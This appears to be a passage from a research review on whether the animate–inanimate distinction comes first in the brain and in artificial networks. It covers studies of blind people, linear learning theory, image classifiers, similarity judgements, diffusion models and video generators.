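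Later work found a different main division in people who had been blind from an early age. Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues (2020), in *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, played sounds from eight categories to 16 blind and 17 sighted people, and showed pictures of the same categories to another 16 sighted people. In ventral cortex, the dissimilarity matrices of the blind listeners and the sighted viewers correlated at 0.34, but their first divisions differed. Hierarchical clustering first separated living from non-living things in the sighted viewers, and people from everything else in the blind listeners. In the blind group, animals stayed with the non-living things even when the tree had four branches.

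Blindness may not fully explain this difference. The sighted listeners also showed no clear split between living and non-living things, and an animal's sound conveys little about the shape and texture visible in a photograph.

Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural specialization for living things does not require visual experience*, used spoken words instead. In both blind and sighted people, a classifier could use activity from several regions, including inferior temporal cortex, to distinguish the names of birds and mammals from the names of places. However, the region that responded more strongly to living things was in the precuneus, near the top and midline of the brain. In ventral cortex, both groups showed only a preference for places, in the medial part. All the inanimate words named places, so the results may not extend to tools or furniture.

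People can learn which things are animate without ever seeing them, and medial ventral cortex also develops its preference for places without sight. There is much weaker evidence that ventral cortex divides animals from objects first in blind people.

### How broad distinctions can come first

Gradual learning, like an inborn plan or slow vision, could explain why broad distinctions appear before narrow ones. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) show that it can produce this order in a very simple network. The input identifies an item, such as a canary, and the output is a list of predicted properties, such as "can fly". The network has one hidden layer and is linear, meaning that each unit only adds up its weighted inputs.

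Take four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose that the two animals share four properties, the two plants share four others, and each item has one property of its own. Singular value decomposition, a standard mathematical technique, breaks this table of items and properties into separate distinctions and gives each a strength *s*, called its singular value. Apart from a part that all four items have in common, the table contains one distinction between animals and plants, one between the canary and the salmon, and one between the oak and the rose. With two items in each group,

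s² (broad) = own properties + 2 × shared properties = 1 + 2 × 4 = 9

s² (narrow) = own properties = 1

The broad distinction therefore has a strength of 3, and the narrower one has a strength of 1. Both strengths come entirely from the training data, and the broad distinction is stronger because more properties correlate with it.

During training, the network's version of each distinction has a strength *a*, which starts at a small value a₀ and grows towards *s*. Saxe and colleagues' equations reduce to

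da/dt = (2/τ) a(s − a)

where τ sets the unit of time. The growth rate depends on *a* itself because the signal passes through two sets of weights, and each set changes quickly only if the other is already large. Learning therefore starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The solution is

a(t) = s exp(2st/τ) / [exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀]

The network has half learned a distinction when a = s/2, which happens at

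t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

The table gives this time for the four items, with τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, and compares it with the time for a network without a hidden layer.

| | Animals against plants (s = 3) | Canary against salmon (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| With a hidden layer | 1.33 | 3.45 |
| Without a hidden layer | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When the network with a hidden layer has half learned the difference between animals and plants, it has learned only about 1% of the difference between the canary and the salmon. At that point, it would predict almost equally strongly that the canary and the salmon can fly. Saxe and colleagues compare such temporary errors to young children's belief that worms have bones. Without a hidden layer, the network learns both distinctions at the same pace, so strong patterns in the data are not enough by themselves to make it learn the broader distinction first.

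The theory can also explain why separate learners develop similar representations. If two of these networks start with small weights and learn from the same data, their hidden patterns will differ only by a rotation. Rotation does not change the distances between patterns, so the networks will have the same dissimilarity matrix. Saxe and colleagues suggest that this may be why monkeys and people represent objects similarly. With large starting weights, the networks' distances can differ even if their predictions are the same.

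### When narrow distinctions win

These equations contain nothing specific to animacy. To represent natural categories, Saxe and colleagues generated artificial data in which properties pass down a family tree and occasionally change. In such data, broader branches have larger singular values. But if the members of a broad category differ strongly enough from each other, the narrower distinction has the larger singular value and the network learns it first. For example, birds and fish might have opposite values on more properties than they share. The theory therefore allows a network to learn middle-level categories such as "bird" before "animal".

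A head start can also reverse the order. If the narrow distinction in the example began at 0.1 instead of 0.001, the network would half learn it at 1.10, before the broad one at 1.33. An inborn tendency to look at faces might similarly let infants learn about faces before animals in general, although the theory does not show that this happens.

The infant scans do not fit the simplest version of the theory well. Leaving aside what all four items have in common, the distinction between animals and plants accounts for about 98% of the variance in the hidden layer when the network has half learned it, but this share falls to 60% once the network has learned the finer distinctions too. In the scans, the correlation for animacy more than tripled between two months and adulthood, while the correlation for individual pictures grew by about 60%. These correlations are not shares of variance, and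 infants may start with some inborn structure, but the theory gives no reason to expect the correlation for the broad division to grow faster than the one for detail.

### From linear networks to real ones

Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs were uncorrelated, but photographs of a dog and a wolf are alike before any learning begins. Real networks are also nonlinear. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes that a deep linear network can represent only linear relationships, however many layers it has. Such a network is useful for showing how depth affects the course of learning.

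Saxe and colleagues compare their solution with an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network that learned the properties of animals and plants. Its hidden layer first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items, so the order does not require linearity. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) also reports that linear networks reproduce the long plateaus and sudden improvements seen in simulations of nonlinear ones. However, the simulation with animals and plants was small and used a list of properties supplied by people, so it does not show that a network would learn these distinctions in the same order from photographs.

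*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends the theory to correlated inputs and studies two concepts that vary independently, shape and colour. In its linear model, how fast a distinction grows depends on the product of its strength in the inputs and its strength in the targets, which are what the network has to predict. A distinction that is prominent in photographs but irrelevant to the targets would therefore not grow. In networks whose units turn negative values into zero, as in most image networks, the course of learning depends more on the inputs and less on the targets.

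Yang and colleagues also ask when a distinction becomes general. For animacy, this would mean that the change in activity from a shoe to a mouse points in the same direction as the change from a sofa to an elephant. They measure the agreement, α, as the cosine of the angle between two such changes, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. At the end of training in the linear model,

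α = [1 − √(ν_x ν_y)] / [1 + √(ν_x ν_y)]

Here ν_x compares how strongly the two concepts interact in the inputs with how strongly the concept of interest varies there, and ν_y does the same for the targets. If both are 0.25, α is 0.6. If the targets represent each concept separately, ν_y is 0 and α is 1, no matter how strongly the concepts interact in the inputs. Labels can therefore produce a general distinction that would otherwise remain tied to particular cases.

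When Yang and colleagues trained a deeper image network on pictures of coloured shapes, this agreement did not rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1. A partly trained network may therefore represent a concept more generally than the finished network does. The researchers also found that agreement increases along the ventral pathway in macaques. Their theory covers two independent concepts rather than a hierarchy, so it does not predict whether animacy comes before finer categories.

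O'Doherty and colleagues tested AlexNet only before and after training, so their results cannot show the order in which it learned distinctions. To test this directly, researchers could save copies of an image network throughout training and measure when it separates animals from objects, dogs from cats, and large things from small ones. They could then repeat the training with far fewer photographs of animals. If the order comes from the data, as Saxe and colleagues' theory implies, the animacy division should appear later, and some other distinction might come first.

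## Animacy in networks trained to recognise images

*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared 37 model representations with those in human and monkey inferior temporal cortex, using the scans and recordings in which Kriegeskorte and colleagues had found the animate–inanimate division. Twenty-seven of the model representations came from older computer vision methods and models of the visual system. Eight were the layers of AlexNet, a deep network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs to sort images into 1,000 categories.

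The table gives each representation's correlation with the human data, using Kendall's τ_A.

| Representation | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Best single older model | 0.14 |
| All 27 older models combined | 0.17 |
| AlexNet, layer 1 | 0.03 |
| AlexNet, layer 7 | 0.24 |
| AlexNet, layer 8 (one score for each label) | 0.13 |
| Animate–inanimate score computed from layer 7 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet's layers and category scores, reweighted | 0.38 |
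| Noise ceiling | 0.26–0.48 |

None of the older models reproduced the animate–inanimate division clearly. Several grouped human faces together, but the face photographs were mostly frontal and looked alike. AlexNet came closer, but its layer 7 separated human from animal faces and natural from artificial objects more strongly than human cortex does, and animate from inanimate things less strongly.

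To correct the proportions, the researchers used 884 other pictures to train three linear classifiers on layer 7, one each for animate things, faces and bodies. They added the classifiers' scores to the eight layers and weighted all eleven to fit the human data, testing each fit on pictures they had left out. The model reached the noise ceiling only after these changes. The same procedure did not help the older models, whose correlation fell from 0.17 to 0.13, so they probably lacked the necessary features altogether.

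The animate–inanimate score is a single number for each picture, yet it matched the human data about as well as the whole of layer 7. It matched the monkey data less closely, at 0.20 compared with 0.29 for layer 7. The monkey recordings therefore contain detail beyond the animate–inanimate split that the network also captures.

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte concluded that explaining inferior temporal cortex requires features learned from labels. However, AlexNet also differed from the older models in its design and in how many pictures it had learned from. Two of the older models had learned from only 884 pictures labelled as animate or inanimate, and did no better than the rest. More recently, in the comparison with infants, a version of AlexNet trained without labels matched the brain about as well as one trained with them.

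### Decodable and dominant

A linear classifier using layer 7 correctly classified pictures as showing animate or inanimate things 96% of the time, where chance was 50%. The same layer separated the two categories less strongly than the cortex did. These results are compatible because a distinction can be decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover it, without being dominant, meaning that it accounts for more of the variation than any other.

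Suppose a layer varies along 100 independent dimensions, each with a variance of 1. On one dimension, every animal scores 1 and every object scores −1. The other 99 have nothing to do with animacy. With enough examples, a classifier can learn to ignore those 99 and sort every picture correctly. Yet animacy accounts for only 1% of the variance. The average squared distance is

99 × 2 = 198 between two animals or two objects

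198 + 2² = 202 between an animal and an object

A tree or map of these distances would show almost no sign of animacy. If the animacy dimension were ten times as long, the second figure would be 198 + 20² = 598, and animacy would account for about half of the variance. The classifier would be 100% accurate in both cases, so its accuracy can't be used to tell them apart.

There is also a middle case, in which animacy is one of several large dimensions. Only a fixed comparison can tell these cases apart.

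In 2021, Storrs and colleagues reweighted nine networks and showed that AlexNet was not the only one with wrong proportions. Before reweighting, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than the normal variation between people in how well they matched human cortex, and afterwards none did. Networks that were deeper or named objects more accurately did not match the cortex any better.

Part of the problem was the large number of minor features. Keeping only the 100 largest dimensions of each layer and weighting them equally raised the trained networks' correlation with the cortex by about a quarter, even before those dimensions were fitted to the brain data. Animacy could be one of the features the networks underweight, as it was in 2014, but this analysis measured the match over all pairs of pictures and did not test the animate–inanimate split separately.

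### A map of objects in monkey cortex

In *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, Bao, She and colleagues (2020) analysed a network first and then the brain. They ran pictures of 51 objects, each from 24 angles, through AlexNet and applied principal component analysis to the responses of its sixth layer. This method finds the direction along which the responses vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first direction ran from spiky objects, which have long, thin parts, to stubby ones, and the second ran from animate to inanimate things.

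The two directions divide objects into four groups: faces (animate and stubby), bodies (animate and spiky), stubby inanimate objects, and spiky inanimate objects. Neurons in monkey inferior temporal cortex formed patches that matched these groups, and the same map recurred at three stages of processing. The researchers found no such clustering for the network's smaller dimensions. In Caltech Magazine's *Object Lesson*, Bao reports knowing of no earlier case in which a deep network correctly predicted an unknown feature of the brain.

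This is good evidence that a network and monkey cortex can share large-scale structure, but weaker evidence that animacy is the first division, because spikiness accounted for more of the variation in the network. When the researchers used a different set of 1,593 images, the second direction instead ran between curved and straight-edged shapes and no longer clearly separated animate from inanimate things. Animals tend to be curved and manufactured things tend to have straight edges, so the second direction may have reflected shape in the original set too.

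Other tests also point to shape. Silhouettes and meaningless "fake objects", chosen because the network placed them in one of the four groups, produced a similar map in the monkeys' brains. The fake objects in the face group did not look like real faces. A patch can therefore respond more strongly to animals because of features most animals have, not because they are animate.

It is less certain that people have the same map. *Spiky and Stubby Objects in Human Visual Perception* reports that two fMRI studies from 2022 and 2023 did not find the spiky–stubby distinction in human cortex, although networks showed it. Hu, Chun and Xu later reported, in *The representation of spiky objects in the human visual cortex*, several human regions that respond more strongly to spiky objects, both animate and inanimate. If they are right, the earlier experiments may have missed the distinction, perhaps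 because of the pictures they used.

### Choosing the odd one out

Similarity judgements let researchers compare people and networks on many more pictures than a scanning session can include. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) analysed the choices of 473 people who saw three photographs at a time and picked the one least like the others. A network's odd one out is the picture left over when the two with the most similar representations are paired, and chance is one in three.

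The networks were vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and can relate any patch to any other. Some had learned from labelled images, some from images alone and some from images with text. The table shows how often the networks agreed with the majority of people, before and after the researchers retrained them on human-like judgements.

| The three pictures | Before | After | One person with the majority of the others |
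|---|---|---|---|
| From three different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| All from one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The first row matters most for broad divisions such as animacy. ViT-B, a medium-sized network trained on labels, scored 36.1%, little better than chance. DINOv2, which had learned from images without labels, scored highest, at 57.4%. Networks trained on labels did very well in the last row, where the task is to recognise that two pictures belong to the same category.

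Ordinary training on labels could explain this pattern. Calling a spaniel a poodle is as much an error as calling it a teapot. The network has to separate the three categories, but the labels do not require it to keep the spaniel closer to the poodle than to the teapot.

In ViT-B, pictures of lizards lay close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. That would be surprising if animacy were the network's first division. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) shows a map of an unmodified classifier in which a buffalo, a spider and grass are close together. But a two-dimensional map leaves out most of a network's dimensions, so these examples show that some animals are near plants, not how large the animate–inanimate division is.

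The odd-one-out scores do not measure that division directly either. If a fraction *p* of the pictures show animals, the chance that three randomly chosen pictures include both animals and other things is

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

Three pictures drawn at random include both animals and non-animals in 75% of trials if half of the pictures show animals, and in 48% if a fifth do. The other trials depend on other distinctions. Lampinen and Greff give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. People choose the starfish as the odd one out, while most networks choose the cat because of superficial features such as colour and background texture. All three are animals, so this disagreement has nothing to do with animacy. With a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, networks and people both choose the cake. The low scores are therefore strong evidence that the networks lack the human hierarchy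 as a whole, but weaker evidence about its first division, between animate and inanimate things.

### Adding the human hierarchy

Muttenthaler and colleagues tried to supply the missing hierarchy. They began with SigLIP-So400m, a network trained to match images with text, and 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that people had made about 1,854 pictures in the THINGS database. They left the network unchanged and learned a linear adjustment of its output **x**:

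**x**′ = W**x** + **b**

The similarity of two pictures is the dot product of their adjusted outputs, s_ij = **x**′ᵢ·**x**′ⱼ. For pictures i, j and k, the model's probability that i and j belong together, which makes k the odd one out, is

P(k is odd) = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)]

For example, if the similarity is 2 for the fox and the cat, 1 for the fox and the starfish, and 0 for the cat and the starfish, the probability of being the odd one out is 67% for the starfish, 24% for the cat and 9% for the fox. Training chooses W and **b** to bring such probabilities close to estimates of how people's choices would divide. It also penalises W for stretching some directions much more than others, to preserve which pictures are close neighbours. The adjusted network, which the researchers call the teacher, agreed with people on 61.7% of held-out THINGS choices, up from 44.2%,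 against a ceiling of 66.7%.

The 1,854 pictures were too few to retrain a large network without overfitting, so the researchers used the teacher's output to sort about 1.3 million photographs into clusters, without using their labels. They then drew 10 million sets of three, with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and computed the teacher's probabilities for each set.

Finally, they trained other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities. For each set, the error was

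Σ P_teacher log(P_teacher / P_student)

summed over the three possible answers. It is zero when the teacher and student agree exactly. A further penalty kept each student's weights close to their starting values, so that it would not lose what it already knew.

After this training, every student scored between 65.7% and 68.6% on pictures from three different categories. People scored 61.9%. The human figure measures how often one person agrees with the majority of the others, and individuals have idiosyncrasies that a network trained on average judgements does not, so the networks' higher scores don't show that they are more humanlike than people.

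Pictures from the same category moved closer together during the retraining, and pictures from very different categories moved apart. Pictures of lizards moved towards those of other animals. The students also became more like each other, but this is not independent convergence, because they all had the same teacher.

### How much was already there

The experiment also included two partial versions of the method. One applied only a linear adjustment, fitted to human choices, to each network. The other retrained the students on an unadjusted teacher, leaving out the human choices. The table gives rank correlations with judgements people made by arranging pictures on a screen, for four networks of the same size and basic design.

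| Network and training | Unmodified | Linear adjustment only | Retrained without human choices | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, labels | 0.056 | 0.225 | 0.444 | 0.748 |
| DINOv2, images alone | 0.492 | 0.710 | 0.522 | 0.743 |
| SigLIP, images with text | 0.277 | 0.735 | 0.366 | 0.751 |
| CapPa, writing captions | 0.373 | 0.729 | 0.393 | 0.739 |

For DINOv2, SigLIP and CapPa, a linear adjustment achieved almost as much as the full method. Much of the human hierarchy was therefore already decodable from these networks' representations, but not dominant in them.

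By contrast, a linear adjustment helped ViT-B only a little, either because the information was missing or because the penalty on uneven stretching limited the adjustment. More than half of its total improvement came from retraining without human choices, even though the unadjusted teacher scored only 0.226. Drawing pictures from different clusters probably helped by directing the training towards broad groups.

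Some of the hierarchy's broad structure came from clusters that the teacher had formed after learning from images and text, rather than from human judgements. Text contains human categories too, so this does not show that photographs alone would have been enough. DINOv2's score of 0.492 is better evidence that they would, because DINOv2 learned without labels or text. The human choices still greatly improved every network, so the networks did not discover the final hierarchy independently.

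The human hierarchy also helped networks recognise things. When the researchers gave networks one labelled example of each category, retraining improved accuracy in 32 of 40 tests. A network can more easily classify lizards as animals from a single example if it already represents all animals as close together. Ordinary training can therefore fail to make a useful division prominent, so the absence of a division in a network does not show that the division has no basis in the world.

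### Visual and semantic dimensions

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, examined which properties networks rely on. They ran the odd-one-out experiment on VGG-16, using its second-to-last layer to generate 20 million choices about 24,102 photographs. They then searched for a small set of dimensions that could predict these choices, and did the same for 4.7 million human choices. They found 70 dimensions for VGG-16 and 68 for people.

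Two raters looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension and judged whether the dimension was mainly visual, such as "green" or "round", mainly semantic, such as "food-related", or a mixture. Most of the human dimensions were semantic. VGG-16 and four other networks relied much more on visual and mixed dimensions. Because the raters' judgements are subjective, the researchers also checked the result with a computer model of word meaning and found a similar pattern.

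This helps explain how a lizard can end up near a plant, and why networks and brains might disagree about objects made to look like animals. However, it cannot show how animacy ranks. The method allows only positive scores, so no dimension can have animals at one end and objects at the other. A broad animate–inanimate division would have to be split across several dimensions, perhaps one for mammals, one for birds and others for tools or furniture. Some visual dimensions may also help separate animals from objects without any one of them representing animacy.

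Van Dyck and Dobs found a similar contrast when they ranked categories by selectivity in both networks and the cortex. The two rankings agreed only moderately. Predicting the networks' ranking took more dimensions than predicting the cortical one, and most of them were visual rather than semantic. They suggest that the cortex favours categories that matter to people, while networks favour those that look distinctive.

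### Networks trained without labels

Newer experiments suggest that animacy is a prominent dimension in some networks trained without labels. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) screened the representations of one such network, DINOv2, for 15 properties of pictures. Only three passed: animacy, real-world size and whether a scene is navigable. The result supports treating animacy as one of several important dimensions, since a property can pass the screen without accounting for the most variation. Konkle and Caramazza found that size is also a main dimension in human ventral cortex.

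In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) tested newer networks, including DINOv3, which learns from images alone, and SigLIP2, which learns from images and text. They trained a linear adjustment of each network's output together with a second network that had to learn thousands of small tasks. In each task, the second network saw a series of pictures and had to work out which fitted a hidden concept, such as "small animals" or "fabric items".

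The adjusted outputs predicted human odd-one-out choices better than the original outputs did for all four networks in the experiment, including choices among pictures from three different categories. The training used no human similarity judgements, but the concepts came from CLIP, an older network trained on images and text, so human categories could still have influenced the training through language.

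When another model learned the same tasks without having to work out each concept from examples, its representations usually matched human choices less well. A need to learn new categories quickly may therefore favour human-like proportions. Because the adjustment was linear, it could only emphasise or recombine information already in the original outputs. So even these newer networks, as originally trained, do not have the human proportions, although the experiment did not measure animacy separately.

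The best evidence that animacy can come first without labels is from Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*. They trained networks that divide into 4, 8 or 16 smaller networks, called experts. A router learns during training which two experts to send each picture to. The networks were trained to match two altered versions of the same photograph, using 100,000 unlabelled photographs from the STL10 collection.

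Individual experts tended to receive mostly animate or mostly inanimate pictures. The researchers trained ten networks of each size from different random starting weights, and the division was stable across them, so chance in the starting weights can't explain it. Labels can't explain it either, because the training data did not mark which pictures showed animals.

However, the choice of photographs could explain the division between animate and inanimate things. STL10's ten labelled categories are six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, and its unlabelled photographs are also mostly of animals and vehicles. A network trained on them has little opportunity to learn a broader division.

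The researchers also tested the trained networks on THINGS, which covers a much wider range of objects. In a network with four experts, the router sent animals to two of them, but those two also tended to receive food, and one received powdery or earth-like things. The other two received furnishings, electronics and vehicles. This division looks more like natural versus artificial than animate versus inanimate. In the human scans by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, by contrast, fruit and vegetables fell on the inanimate side.

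The images an expert receives can also differ from those it responds to most strongly. One expert seemed to specialise in deer when the researchers tested it on STL10, but on THINGS it turned out to respond most strongly to grainy textures.

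## Animacy in image generators and language models

A diffusion model, the kind of image generator behind Boger and Firestone's visual anagrams, starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce a picture. At some step the picture becomes an animal or an object, so researchers can measure whether this happens before or after the model determines its other features.

### From noise to a picture

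To train a diffusion model, researchers add noise to photographs. If **x**₀ is a photograph written as a list of pixel values, the noisy version is

**x** = **x**₀ + σ**ε**

where **ε** is a list of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and σ is the noise level. The network receives **x** and σ and has to guess **x**₀. Many different photographs could lie behind a very noisy image, and the guess with the smallest average error is a blend of them. At high noise levels the network's guess is therefore a blur, which sharpens as σ falls.

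To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise. If D is the network's guess, the program moves the image a little way in the direction

(D − **x**) / σ²

which is the direction in which noisy images become more likely. It then lowers σ and repeats. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, mostly used 256 such steps. Some programs also add a little fresh noise at each step, so the same half-finished image can turn into different pictures.

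### Abrupt changes of class

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, added noise to photographs for some of an image generator's 1,000 steps, then used the generator to remove it. The generator had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without the labels. After a little noise, only details such as a leopard's eyes changed. When noise was added for about half the steps, the class of the picture suddenly changed.

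To measure this, they passed 10,000 photographs and their regenerated versions through a separate recognition network. In the network's last layer, the similarity between the two versions dropped sharply near the halfway point, while in the first layers it declined smoothly. Beyond the drop, the two versions were most similar in the first layers, because the generator had reused pieces of the old picture in the new one. In one case, the armrests of a sofa took the shape of a car's headlights.

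Sclocchi and colleagues explain the abrupt change with an artificial world in which each class produces a few large parts, which produce smaller parts over several levels. If each split produces two parts, a class has eight of the smallest features after three levels. Noise damages these features, and the best way to recover the class is to combine their evidence level by level, from the smallest parts up. Below a critical noise level, the evidence gets stronger at each step, and above it the evidence fades. With many levels, the class is therefore either almost certain or almost lost, while the chance of recovering any one small feature changes gradually. Favero (2025) reports in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* that experiments on both images and language confirm the predicted transition.

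In the paper's examples, a leopard becomes a wolf or a butterfly, a dog becomes a jaguar, and the car becomes a sofa. None of these changes crosses the animate–inanimate boundary, as one would expect if that distinction survives more noise than finer ones. But these are only a few examples, and changes of class were counted in the experiment without counting how many crossed the boundary.

### Animals and vehicles

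Khilar came closest to measuring when an image generator settles on an animal or an object. Khilar used a generator trained without labels on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. Khilar paused the generation of 320 images at 12 noise levels, restarted it 12 times from each pause, and used a separate network to identify the results. A question about an image's content counted as settled once at least 11 of the 12 restarts agreed with the image's final outcome, at that noise level and at every lower one.

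For the typical image, the choice between an animal and a vehicle was fixed at a noise level of 2.4, and the kind of animal or vehicle at 1.1. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so at 2.4 the standard deviation of the noise is larger than the whole range from black to white.

Khilar also measured when the generator settled between the two classes in each pair, such as deer and truck. The result depends on how many restarts are allowed to end in the wrong class.

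| Restarts that may still cross over | An animal and a vehicle | Two vehicles | Two animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.16 | 1.61 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 3.15 | 2.60 | 1.52 |
| 20% | 5.29 | 4.01 | 3.02 |

The choice between an animal and a vehicle comes first in every row. It comes at about twice the noise level of the choice between two animals, but at only 1.2 to 1.3 times the noise level of the choice between two vehicles. So the generator distinguishes a ship from a truck almost as early as a ship from a deer, and distinguishes one animal from another late. Individual images don't strictly follow this order. For example, the generator may rule out a car while a truck and a deer are both still possible.

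The earlier paper *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models* (Handke, Koulischer and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tendency in another generator trained on CIFAR-10. Contrasting pairs of classes, such as deer and car, separated relatively early in the generation process.

### Why large differences come first

A simple calculation shows where this order could come from. Suppose that the pictures in two equally common groups form two round clouds, with a distance Δ between their centres and a spread σ₀ within each. Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, show that how well anyone can tell the groups apart at noise level σ depends on

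λ = Δ² / (σ₀² + σ²)

Their equations imply that the best possible guess is right with probability Φ(√λ / 2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that animals and vehicles are 8 units apart, cats and dogs are 4 units apart, and the spread within each group is negligible. At a noise level of 4, the best guess is right 84% of the time for animals and vehicles but only 69% for cats and dogs. The guess for cats and dogs reaches 84% only when the noise has fallen to 2. In this idealised case, the distinction with the largest difference in pixels appears first.

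The order therefore reflects the photographs more than the generator. Khilar points out that in a perfect generator, the share of restarts that end in a class equals the probability, under the training data, of that class given the noisy image. Any two perfect generators trained on CIFAR-10 would settle questions in the same order, however they represented animals internally.

This could support the idea that the division belongs to the world, if the largest difference among photographs is between those of animals and the rest. But that difference may have little to do with animacy. Khilar used a measurement that needs less computation and ranks pairs of classes in nearly the same order as the restarts, and could predict its results closely from each class's average image and the way its pixels vary together (r = 0.89). These statistics capture properties such as overall colour and layout.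 All the inanimate classes in CIFAR-10 are vehicles, as in the STL10 photographs that Tangtartharakul and Storrs used, so this experiment can't show when a generator would separate an animal from a chair or a pear.

Results with broader sets of pictures show that animals do not always come first. Handke and colleagues measured how much uncertainty remains about a two-way question at each noise level:

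H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

averaged over many images, where *p* is the probability of one answer. H is 1 when the noisy image gives no clue and 0 when it settles the question. In a generator trained on ImageNet, the uncertainty about most classes fell within a similar range of intermediate noise. It fell earlier for "tiger shark" and later for "paintbrush", which fits an animate–inanimate order but is only one example on each side.

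They also gave Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, the prompt "a wooden chair" with and without a few extra words. It determined whether the walls would be blue before it determined whether the picture would contain a cat. Wall colour affects much more of such a picture than a cat does. The researchers acknowledge that the extra words may have changed more than intended, but the result makes it unlikely that image generators generally determine whether a picture will contain an animal before they determine its other features.

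Another approach recovers a tree of categories from a generator. *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (2026) describes adding noise to test pictures and then moving each one uphill to the nearest peak of the generator's probability distribution. As the noise increases, more pictures end up at the same peak, and these mergers form the branches of a tree. So far, the experiment covers only handwritten digits and clothing. Its trees join 2s with 8s and shoes with bags, and meaning is very unlikely to explain the match between the digits, at least. If the experiment used a wide range of photographs, the last groups to merge would show the generator's first division.

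### What Stable Diffusion takes from text

Stable Diffusion consists of separately trained parts. The text encoder of CLIP, an image–text network, turns the prompt into lists of numbers. A denoising network then uses these numbers at every step. In *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) investigated which part contains the knowledge that a bear is dangerous or has feelings.

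Braunstein and colleagues used 1,000 nouns as prompts. People had already rated each noun from 1 to 5 on 229 questions, such as whether the thing is dangerous. The researchers fitted a linear regression to predict each rating from the activity in each layer of the text encoder, CLIP, and at each of 50 denoising steps, then tested it on nouns they had left out. Ratings on almost every question were predictable to some extent throughout. The predictions were most accurate at the last layer of the text encoder and significantly less accurate in the denoising network. The researchers conclude that CLIP supplies the humanlike meaning and that the denoising process mainly turns it into a picture.

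Predictions for questions about animacy, such as whether a thing has legs, can run or is conscious, had smaller errors than average at every stage. The researchers interpret this as a strong understanding of animacy, but the size of the errors also depends on how much the ratings vary. If 5% of the nouns had a rating of 5 for feathers and the rest had a rating of 1, a regression that had learned nothing and always predicted the average would have a typical error (the root mean square) of 0.87. If half of the nouns had a rating of 5, the same regression would have an error of 2. Most nouns name things without tails or paws, so small errors for such questions are not enough to show that the network represents animacy especially well.

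The comparison between the text encoder and the denoising network is also uneven, because the prompt names the object and the random noise contains no information about it. The denoising network therefore depends on the text encoder to specify a bear. It could still have made the bear's properties easier to read out, so it is informative that it did not. But the experiment does not show that a generator without text would fail to represent animacy. Braunstein and colleagues suggest testing such generators next.

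Their result makes Stable Diffusion weaker as independent evidence. If it separates animals from objects, it may do so because CLIP does, and CLIP learned from 400 million pictures with human-written text. Agreement between Stable Diffusion and CLIP would then be one finding counted twice. The same applies to networks that depend on CLIP less directly, such as those of Demircan and colleagues, whose training tasks used concepts from CLIP. The generators that Sclocchi and colleagues and Khilar tested had no text encoder, so they provide better independent evidence, although people had chosen the photographs to represent particular categories.

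### Video generators and the visual cortex

*Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (Bang, Chung and Kim, 2026) compares video generators with fMRI data from ten people who watched 1,102 three-second clips. The main generator, Helios, received each clip and produced the next second of video. For comparison, the older model from which Helios was developed received noisy versions of the clips and had to restore them. The text prompt was left empty for both models, though the older one was originally trained to make videos from text.

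The researchers used regression to predict the response at each point on the cortex from each network's activity. They fitted the regressions on 1,000 clips and tested them on the other 102. The table shows the share of explainable variance that each network's activity predicted.

| Part of the visual cortex | Producing the next second | Restoring the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex | 24% | 24% |
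| Ventral areas | 40% | 33% |
| Motion-sensitive areas | 44% | 36% |

Bang and colleagues see this as indirect evidence that high-level visual cortex predicts what will happen next. The match may also reflect how well Helios summarises the clip it has already received, in addition to any prediction. Helios matched the brain best at the first denoising step, when the part of its input that would become the future video was still pure noise, so whatever matched the brain at that point must have come from the clip. Self-supervised video networks, which do not generate anything, matched the visual cortex even better, though their lead shrank in higher areas.

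The experiment cannot show whether Helios separates animals from objects. Its main analysis did not compare clips with and without animals, and its regressions reweighted the network's features, so the analysis could not have shown which division comes first in the generator.

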